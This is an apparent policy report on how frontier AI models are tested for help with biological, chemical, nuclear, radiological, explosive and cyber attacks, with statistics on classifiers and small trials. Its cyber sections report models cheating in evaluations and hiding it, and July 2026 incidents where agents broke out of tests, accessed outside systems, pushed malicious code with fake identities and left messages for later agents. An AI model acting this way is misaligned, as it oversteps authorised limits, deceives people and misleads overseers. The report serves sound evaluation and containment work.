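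A newer small trial, reported in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), used a different baseline. The developers of the Beam model had novices use either Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Nobody did any laboratory work, and the results were not statistically significant. The trial tests what Beam would add to models already available, but it can't show how much either model helps compared with the internet alone.

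### What developers and governments report about newer models

In December 2025, UK AISI reported that leading models could reliably write scientific protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to Hindustan Times. This is stronger evidence than a good score on multiple-choice questions, because a protocol has to fit many steps together. But it only covers what models can write, and most novices could still fail in the laboratory. The RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argued that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons.

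Britain has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is meant to speed up medical research and prevent misuse. Its dependence on the companies could create a conflict of interest if it also evaluates their models.

OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as High in biology and chemistry, its level for meaningful help to novices. It uses four tests for that level and reports that Astra exceeded its warning line on three. These are the figures for three of the four:

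| Test | Warning line, from expert scores | Astra | Astra with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Correcting published procedures (108 questions) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Practical know-how (60 questions) | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |

Astra fell short of the experts on the test that required it to explain a correction in its own words. OpenAI says two of the four tests may be too easy to remain useful for testing current models, and that laboratory studies could change its conclusion. OpenAI now uses four tests of biological design and prediction for its higher level, Critical, and Astra did not pass the threshold on any of them.

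Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1, its threshold for known weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for new ones. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model, also fell short of CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Both companies are therefore applying safeguards for a danger that the only large laboratory trial didn't confirm. This is reasonable, because the trial tested models that are now more than a year old and couldn't exclude a moderate effect even for those. But officials should take "treated as High" to mean that the company can't rule out the danger, since nobody has measured it in a laboratory with the newer models.

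METR suggests running laboratory trials about twice a year to check whether developers are still interpreting the quicker tests used for each release correctly. Four new frontier models came out while the 2025 trial was under way, so a trial for every release isn't practical. The proposal depends on developers being able to tighten their safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this after release, so it needs the evidence beforehand.

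Chemical weapons get less attention in these tests. OpenAI gives priority to biology because the potential harm is greater, and uses its biological results as indicators for the combined category. But Amazon's results suggest that a model's biological and chemical capabilities can differ. Experts rated 69% of the chemical plans written with the model as expert-level or better for the quality of instruction, compared with 19% of the biological plans. An official reviewing a claim about "biological and chemical" capability should ask which chemical tests the developer ran.

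### Who checks the results

CAISI's chemical and biological team evaluates models' ability to do computational tasks, including predicting and designing biological molecules. NIST says the team also builds benchmarks to track specialised chemical and biological models, and interprets what the results mean for national security. The team works with experts in government and industry to improve the methods. NIST's description does not include laboratory trials with people, so developers can't assume that a CAISI evaluation will include them.

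One Anthropic system card covers red-teaming with CAISI for a higher level of biological risk. But a company's agreement with CAISI doesn't require either side to publish the findings.

For the public record, the most detailed standard is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. It has 28 criteria in six categories and comes with model examples of good reporting. Broadly, it asks developers to publish:

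- what threat the test relates to, and what result would cause concern
- how many questions there were, what they looked like and how the developer marked them
- which version of the model the developer tested, with which safeguards and tools
- how the model scored, and how uncertain the score is
- how people did on the same test, and who those people were
- how the developer got from the scores to its conclusion about risk

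These details can change the meaning of a score. If a developer reports 60% without saying whether refusals counted as wrong answers, the reader can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or refused to answer. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used the standard to compare three developers' reports from the spring of 2025, and Gupta and colleagues say no report met all the criteria.

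Developers also have good reasons to withhold some of this. A published question about a dangerous procedure may teach someone the procedure, and models may learn the answers if the questions end up in their training data. OpenAI has never published its 60 questions on practical know-how, which protects the test but prevents outsiders from judging whether the questions are realistic or the answers correct. Transcripts from expert red-teaming present the same problem, because the most worrying passages are the riskiest to release.

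A cleared outside reviewer could see the confidential material and publish a conclusion without revealing the details. Anthropic gave outside groups a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to examine for some risks, such as the model acting on its own. It disclosed no such review for chemical and biological weapons, although its conclusion on those weapons depended heavily on the opinions of a few experts. CAISI and UK AISI are well placed to do this work because they already have access to unreleased models.

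### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who gets good advice from a model still needs biological material, and one way to get it is to order synthetic DNA. Sellers can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check the customer's identity. If the order or the customer looks suspicious, they can ask questions, refuse the order or contact the authorities. Many of the larger companies have screened orders and customers voluntarily since 2009 through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

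The federal government tried to spread screening through its own spending. Under Executive Order 14110, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening in April 2024. Federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that declared they screened orders. The framework did not bind privately funded buyers or the companies that sold to them.

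In Executive Order 14292 of 5 May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, President Trump told the science office to revise or replace the screening framework within 90 days and to review it at least every four years. The order is mostly about laboratory experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, but it also calls for screening that is "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" and for enforcement through the terms of federal grants. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

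The 90-day deadline passed on 3 August 2025, and the office had still not published a replacement by early 2026. Under the old framework, suppliers were due to start checking sequences as short as 50 genetic letters, instead of 200, in October 2026, but the 2025 order left that date uncertain. A laboratory with federal money should ask the agency that funds it which requirements apply, and should use a supplier that screens orders even if the agency doesn't require it.

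The delay is hard to reconcile with the administration's own plans. In its July 2025 Action Plan, the White House proposed to require screening and customer checks for all federally funded institutions, with enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also wanted suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, since a buyer refused by one company can otherwise go to another. A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2026 would go further by requiring suppliers to screen orders regardless of who is paying. The European Commission proposed screening requirements in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act.

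Better models will also make it harder to screen DNA orders. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, AI agents have already outperformed the median human expert on test tasks that involve getting a DNA order past screening. Suppliers need to test their screening systems against current models. A framework that the government reviews every four years would be too slow to keep up unless it lets the technical requirements change more often.

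## Testing for help with nuclear, radiological and explosive weapons

A developer can't test a model for help with nuclear weapons on its own, because American law restricts the questions, the correct answers and even the scores. To test for help with biological weapons, it can hire virologists, write the questions and mark the answers itself.

### Why a company needs the government

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of information called *Restricted Data*, which Congress kept, with a revised definition, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It covers all data about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material that goes into them, or using that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Restricted Data is secret from the start, or "born secret" as lawyers call it, while most other government information becomes secret only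 when an official classifies it. The government has long read the definition to include the work of private people who never saw a government document.

The courts have never settled how far this doctrine goes. In 1979 the government won a temporary injunction stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The article drew on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. No court appears to have applied the doctrine to a language model's output, so it is unclear where a company would stand legally if its model produced accurate weapons design information.

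A company without security clearance can write questions only from public material, so its test shows whether the model has learned what is already public. A model that correctly filled the gaps in the public record would be more dangerous, but the company could not recognise such a model. Hiring a retired weapons designer doesn't solve this, because a designer who marked one answer right and another wrong would reveal to the company which design works.

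OpenAI tested whether o1, a reasoning model from late 2024, could help with nuclear and radiological weapons, but used no classified information or Restricted Data. According to the model's system card, o1 correctly answered 70% of 87 multiple-choice questions on subjects that included radiation exposure and the sabotage of nuclear plants. Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote all the questions. OpenAI believed that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon, but said that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy's involvement.

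A result labelled "CBRN" may come from testing that included no automated nuclear questions. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) names question sets in biology and chemistry in its section on CBRN weapons. Amazon also runs trials with people, and those run by Gupta and colleagues included nuclear and radiological scenarios. An official reading a CBRN score should check which of the four weapon types the developer tested, and how.

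### How the government tests a model

The best-known programme began in April 2024, when the NNSA, the nuclear stockpile agency, started testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

The company first makes a copy of the model available inside a secure government system. Cleared staff then question the model and judge its answers against what they know about real weapons. Finally, NNSA decides what it can tell the company. In a WIRED interview excerpted in Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, Marina Favaro, who oversees national security policy at Anthropic, said NNSA went on to test successive Claude models in its secure cloud and sent back feedback. The cancelled Memorandum 25 had also called for automated tests, some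 using Restricted Data, but NNSA has not announced whether it built them.

Developers get much less back than they would from a biology test. Besides the feedback, Anthropic received a list of *risk indicators*, signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with the company. NNSA doesn't appear to have published any questions, scores or pass mark. If a developer announces that NNSA has tested its model, outsiders learn that qualified people examined the model, but not how well the model did.

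Employees with security clearances could receive fuller results. OpenAI has such employees, and Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports that they were to advise on AI safety when the weapons laboratories began using OpenAI's models. But cleared employees can't share secret findings with uncleared colleagues, who may be training the next model.

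### What is known of the programme in 2026

The presidential mandate for the Department of Energy's tests ended in June 2026. Such tests might also be possible under CAISI's agreements with developers, which allow testing in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

On 30 June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system for secret Restricted Data, built with Amazon Web Services. It is the first cloud with agency-wide authorisation to handle such data, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. NNSA says the system will support the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for using AI in science. It might also make it easier to bring in a company's model for testing, but NNSA has not announced plans to use it that way. In an undated funding request, the Technology Modernization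 Fund lists AI risks to nuclear security among NNSA's reasons for wanting money.

It is unclear whether NNSA still tests the models of Anthropic, its best-documented partner. President Trump told federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, Salem (2026) reported in March in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. A senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist in September, according to Curi (2026) in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*. The tests may have continued, because NNSA belongs to the Department of Energy and testing a product is different from relying on it. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly whether they did.

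### The nuclear classifier

In August 2025 Anthropic and NNSA announced a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations about nuclear subjects as worrying or harmless. Anthropic built it using NNSA's risk indicators and ran it on some of Claude's traffic.

Because NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic generated these from NNSA's example prompts, and they numbered more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the classifier on them and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

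The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. From these figures a reader can work out the mix of prompts. All the errors were missed worrying prompts, so:

share of worrying prompts = 3.8% ÷ 5.2% ≈ 73%

That leaves about 27% harmless prompts, or roughly 80 if there were 300 in all. Zero false alarms in 80 prompts is a good result, but the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%. By a standard rule of thumb, a test with no errors in *n* attempts is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3 ÷ *n*. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

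This matters because worrying conversations are rare. Suppose there are a million conversations, of which 100 are worrying. A classifier that catches 94.8% of those will flag about 95. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,900, it will produce about 1,000 false flags. Only 95 of the 1,095 flags, or about 9%, will then be right. The 0.1% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

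| Assumed false-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Review time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% | 16 hours |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% | 91 hours |
| 1% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 840 hours |
| 3.7% | 95 | 37,000 | 0.3% | 3,090 hours |

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a classifier here, because one that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% of these conversations correctly but miss every worrying one.

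At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about eleven of every twelve flagged conversations would be harmless, so a flag justifies having a person look at the conversation, but not closing an account or calling the FBI. One reviewer could check the flagged conversations in a little over two weeks, which is manageable. At a rate of 1%, the work would take about five months, and tired reviewers would probably start dismissing flags without reading them properly.

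A second automated check can reduce reviewers' workload. Anthropic found that its classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East. When another tool summarised several flagged conversations together, it correctly identified them as discussions of the news. If a second check removed 95% of the false flags and kept 95% of the true ones, reviewers would see about 90 worrying conversations and 50 harmless ones, so 64% of the flags would be right. However, about ten of the original 100 worrying conversations would never reach a reviewer, including the five that the classifier missed.

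Secrecy also makes it harder to review conversations, because an employee without a clearance may see that a user is asking for weapons information but be unable to tell whether the model's answer was accurate. The company may need NNSA to judge the most serious cases, and would have to decide in advance how to send them without exposing other users' conversations.

There is some evidence that the classifier works outside the artificial test. It caught prompts that Anthropic staff had deliberately made worrying, without knowing the classifier was running. Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. Companies that serve their own models could use the same approach, but the developer of an open-weight model can't monitor conversations on other people's computers.

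### Theft and sabotage

Since nuclear material is harder to get than knowledge, some experts would rather test whether a model helps someone steal the material. The Frontier Model Forum held workshops on this in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research centre. According to the Forum's *Research Update* (2026), participants considered the most severe outcomes to be the theft of material usable in a bomb and sabotage that releases radiation from a nuclear facility.

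They identified three ways models might help with either. A model could combine scattered public information to find a facility's weak points, improve an attack plan, or write convincing messages to deceive the staff. The first is perhaps the most distinctive. Civilian nuclear operators publish a lot about safety, which was less risky when people had to request documents and piece them together by hand.

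VCDNP's *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025) argues that people can make significant progress on this without discussing how a weapon works. That avoids only part of the secrecy problem, since information about guards, alarms and vulnerabilities is often sensitive or classified too. A developer could invent a facility, write plausible public documents about it, and compare how well people find its weaknesses with and without the model. The Forum wants to develop tests that use no classified information, but hasn't published any.

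The Forum also suggests that stress-testing the facilities may be more appropriate than focusing on the models. This is reasonable because a facility with better locks and networks is safer whichever model an attacker uses. But AI developers fund the Forum, and this approach would leave much of the work to nuclear operators.

### Radiological weapons

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Developers often test for help with radiological and nuclear weapons together, as OpenAI did with o1, although the two present different obstacles. A radiological attacker needs no bomb design or enrichment plant. An accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia in 1987 shows how little expertise it takes to expose people to radiation. Scavengers broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine without knowing what was inside, and four people died and about 250 were contaminated.

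A combined score can therefore mislead, because a model that knows nothing useful about bomb design might still help someone plan a radiological attack. Gupta and colleagues found radiological uplift in written plans, which gives some reason for concern, but nobody appears to have published a follow-up.

Official attention has mostly gone to areas other than nuclear, radiological and explosive weapons. Order 14110 required the Department of Homeland Security to report to the President on AI and CBRN threats. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished the 24-page report in late April 2024, and it became public in June, according to MeriTalk. In the report, the office warned of attackers' "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024).

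Despite that wording, the report focused on chemical and biological agents, according to CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI’s Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024). Its contributors included experts from the Department of Energy, AI companies and universities. The report is now mainly of historical interest because the order behind it is no longer in force and models have improved a great deal.

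No American agency appears to have published a radiological test, a threshold for radiological help or instructions for measuring it. The appendices to NIST AI 800-1 don't cover the subject either. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* covers radiological threats and aims to develop a shared understanding of how to evaluate them. For now, a developer has to design its own test. It should report the result separately from the nuclear one and ask NNSA or CAISI to check the scenarios.

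### Explosives

The E in CBRNE mostly means conventional bombs, including the improvised devices that terrorists and criminals make. These need less expertise than the other weapons because instructions are easy to find and some ingredients have ordinary commercial uses. In 1995 a truck bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168 people, and the men responsible had no scientific training.

At least one known case involves a chatbot. On 1 January 2025 a soldier shot himself inside a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas before the vehicle blew up in an explosion he had planned, injuring seven people. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. OpenAI said the model had given him publicly available information along with warnings. The case doesn't establish uplift, because he was an experienced special forces soldier and a search engine might have helped him just as much.

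There is even less public guidance on explosives than on radiological weapons. The Action Plan lists them as a risk, but no government appears to have published a test, a threshold or a set of questions for them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, uses the category CBRN, which leaves out explosives. There also appears to be no public evaluation of frontier models that focuses on explosives.

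Secrecy is a weaker excuse for explosives than for nuclear weapons. American law makes it a crime to teach bomb-making if the teacher intends a violent federal crime or knows that the student does, but it has no equivalent of Restricted Data for ordinary explosives. A developer can therefore hire bomb disposal experts to write questions and mark the answers. The gap more likely exists because governments expect little uplift from a model when so much is already public. Their guess is reasonable, but a paper-based controlled trial, like those for biology, would be an inexpensive way to check it.

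Developers forbid this use. Anthropic, for example, added high-yield explosives to the weapons named in its usage policy in 2025. Testing whether a model refuses requests for help with these weapons is worthwhile, but it measures a safeguard. A company that has run only that test should not claim to have measured how much its model could help someone build a bomb.

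## Testing offensive cyber capability

Cyber tests are closer to real misuse than tests for biological or nuclear weapons, because testers can let a model attack a computer network they own but can't safely build such a weapon to find out whether a model helps. Their main weakness is that usually nobody is trying to stop the model. They are also risky, because the model may attack something outside the test, as happened several times in July 2026.

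### Puzzles, real software and whole networks

The simplest test is a capture-the-flag challenge, a security puzzle in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small target system to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag. A computer can mark the result, so testers can run many attempts with little effort. UK AISI uses 95 such narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

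Models have improved quickly at these puzzles. They completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at such tasks 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes on one task that might take a human expert about 12 hours, Digital Today reports.

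A puzzle tests one skill at a time, and the model can assume that a solution exists. A real attacker has to combine many skills and may be looking for a weakness that isn't there.

The second kind of test uses real software. In some of these tests, the model must turn a known flaw into a working attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one such benchmark, ExploitBench. The company worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a newer test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which OpenAI is disclosing to the software's maintainers. Anyone who runs this kind of test needs a plan for reporting the flaws a model finds.

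Other tests use current products with no known flaws. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, describes giving Astra goals to achieve against ordinary commercial software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol did about equally well at both levels, so the difficulty labels are probably rough. Failures are also hard to interpret, because a product may have no flaw that anyone could find in the time allowed.

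The third kind, a *cyber range*, is a simulated network in which the model must complete a whole attack. UK AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. A second range, Cooling Tower, involves industrial control systems. On both ranges, the model starts with access to the network, so neither tests whether the model could break in from outside.

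These two ranges also have no active defenders. A company with a good security team may notice an intruder, cut off its access and repair the damage during the attack. On the ranges, the model can set off alarms without consequence and keep trying different approaches. UK AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it is inside, and says it can't be sure about well-defended ones.

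All three kinds of test measure what the model can do alone. A criminal who directs the attack might achieve more, because they can supply judgement where the model gets stuck. To measure uplift, testers would have to compare people working with and without the model, as in the biology trials.

### What ten attempts can establish

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts per version are too few to show that the success rate had doubled.

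If a model's true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, its chance of succeeding exactly *k* times in *n* attempts is:

P(k) = [n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

A 95% interval contains the values of *p* that fit the result reasonably well. If the true rate were 6.7%, the model would succeed three or more times in ten only 2.5% of the time. If it were 65%, the model would succeed three or fewer times only 2.5% of the time. The interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts therefore runs from about 7% to 65%. The same calculation gives these results:

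| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 (Mythos Preview, April) | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 (newer version, May) | 60% | 26% to 88% |

The April and May intervals overlap substantially. If both versions had the same ability and 9 of the 20 attempts succeeded overall, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three successes about 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement from 30% to 60%, UK AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version. However, the newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which suggests that it was better.

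Even in ten attempts, a single genuine success proves that the model can do the task. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls this a lower bound on capability. A lower bound is enough for some danger thresholds, since a criminal doesn't need a reliable tool. With a 30% chance on each attempt, an attacker who could try ten similar networks would have a 97% chance of getting into at least one. Even if the chance on each attempt were 7%, the bottom of the interval, the attacker would have about a 50% chance of getting into at least one.

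Failure is much weaker evidence than success. A model that failed all ten attempts could still have a success rate as high as 31%. It might also do better with a larger token budget. UK AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit.

The intervals also reflect only the variation between repeated attempts at the same network, with the same tools and budget. A thousand attempts on The Last Ones would give a precise success rate for that network, but little information about a hospital with different software. An official reviewing a cyber result should ask how many networks the developer used as well as how many times the model tried.

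### How fast models are improving

UK AISI also tracks progress with a *time horizon*, the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability. The institute measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need to complete it. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, which is similar to the 4.2 months given by METR's data on software tasks. Over a year, a time horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the earlier rate and about an hour and a half at the later one.

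Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted, but nobody can say by how much. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. To keep results comparable, UK AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a small fraction of what it allows on a cyber range. Without that limit, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. The human times for most of the tasks are experts' estimates, because UK AISI has timed people on only a little over a third of them.

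The institute built harder ranges in response. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and UK AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in.

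On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The intervals for the two Astra models' success rates start at 72% and 74%, so the evidence that they can reliably attack this network is much stronger than the evidence for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. A successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra typically cost $168.

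The result has important limits. UK AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though no login credentials. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that the network had automated defences but no human security team. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*). But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

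The result also does not show that OpenAI is ahead of its competitors, because UK AISI has not yet reported testing other companies' models on this range. In the next version, some runs will start outside the network and others inside it, so that the institute can measure breaking in separately from the later stages of the attack.

### What American testers have published

CAISI has a cyber team that tests how well models find flaws, develop attacks and automate other cyber work, according to NIST. It has published much less than UK AISI. In late 2024, while CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute, it and UK AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. o1 solved 45% of a set of 40 public security puzzles, compared with 35% for the best of the other models tested. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models did worse than leading American models on cyber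 tasks.

In July 2026 the British and American centres jointly evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found it trailed the leading American closed models, according to UK AISI's summary. The public results therefore give a better picture of Chinese models than of the unreleased American ones that CAISI sees under its agreements. There are also no public scores from the NSA's classified benchmark under Order 14409, though a White House official said officials had completed the voluntary testing framework on time (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

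UK AISI has also measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If it stayed at four to seven months, an open-weight model would match the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026.

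### Models that cheat

A model can get a high score without solving the problem. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, defines cheating as reaching the goal through actions that are forbidden or outside the task's scope. Some models searched the internet for the solution. Others attacked the system they were running on, or probed the marking software for the answer. Every model UK AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time, without being prompted to.

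Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Models did not consistently disclose their cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left it out too. UK AISI uses another AI model to search the records of each run and has people review them by hand before it publishes a capability score. Developers should do the same, since a score from unreviewed runs may partly measure how well the model cheats.

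In one case, UK AISI set up a task incorrectly, which made it impossible to complete. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage, but it set off a security alert and showed that a model with internet access might use that access to attack something other than its target.

### The incidents of July 2026

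Four days after UK AISI published that account, AI agents in another of its cyber tests began targeting people and organisations outside the institute. Similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic also became public that month.

OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cyber evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). METR, which investigated the incident, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them from one another.

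Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during its cyber evaluations. A test environment run by another company was misconfigured and connected to the open internet.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that AI agents took on the live internet while the institute was comparing two cyber ranges. The institute had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The comparison used seven models and 122 runs, and the unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

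In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledged that only human vigilance had prevented harm in several cases. One agent also left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used.

The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Nobody had been monitoring the agents live with the means to block their actions.

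The instructions had gaps too. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. But it included no specific instruction to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for tools. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to infer that it could succeed only by going outside the task. This mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents with correct instructions did the same.

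The software developer Simon Willison was not surprised that agents attacked real targets when UK AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the model developers' cyber classifiers. His criticism is fair, especially since the institute had already seen a model misuse an outside service. UK AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It could also have provided tools more safely by putting copies of them inside the test environment.

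### Containing a model under test

After its investigation, UK AISI concluded that it and other evaluators should control internet access more tightly, monitor tests live, and design tests on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its instructions. The table compares these lessons with what went wrong and adds two precautions that follow from the incidents.

| Part of the procedure | What went wrong | Precaution | Basis |
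|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | UK AISI allowed it; at Anthropic, a misconfiguration left it open | Block it by default and justify any exception | UK AISI |
| Monitoring | General security systems noticed the traffic after three days | Watch each run live, with the ability to block actions | UK AISI |
| Task design | Some agents believed there was no permitted solution | Check that the intended route works before the test | UK AISI |
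| Separation of agents | Agents at OpenAI and UK AISI communicated with one another | Block shared channels and remove leftover accounts and files between runs | Inference from the incidents |
| Permission | The prompt left some uses of the internet unaddressed | Forbid everything that the instructions don't expressly allow | Inference from the incidents |

A developer should also test the containment, for example by trying to reach an outside website from inside the environment before each set of runs. The developer should decide in advance who can stop a test and whom to notify if an agent gets out, including any regulator that sets a reporting deadline.

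Companies that let outsiders test their models have to agree on these arrangements with the testers. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) consulted 39 experts on how to give outside evaluators secure access to frontier models, and produced a matrix of the risks of different kinds of access. In October, UK AISI published an update on the security of its test environment and a post on technical best practice for developers.

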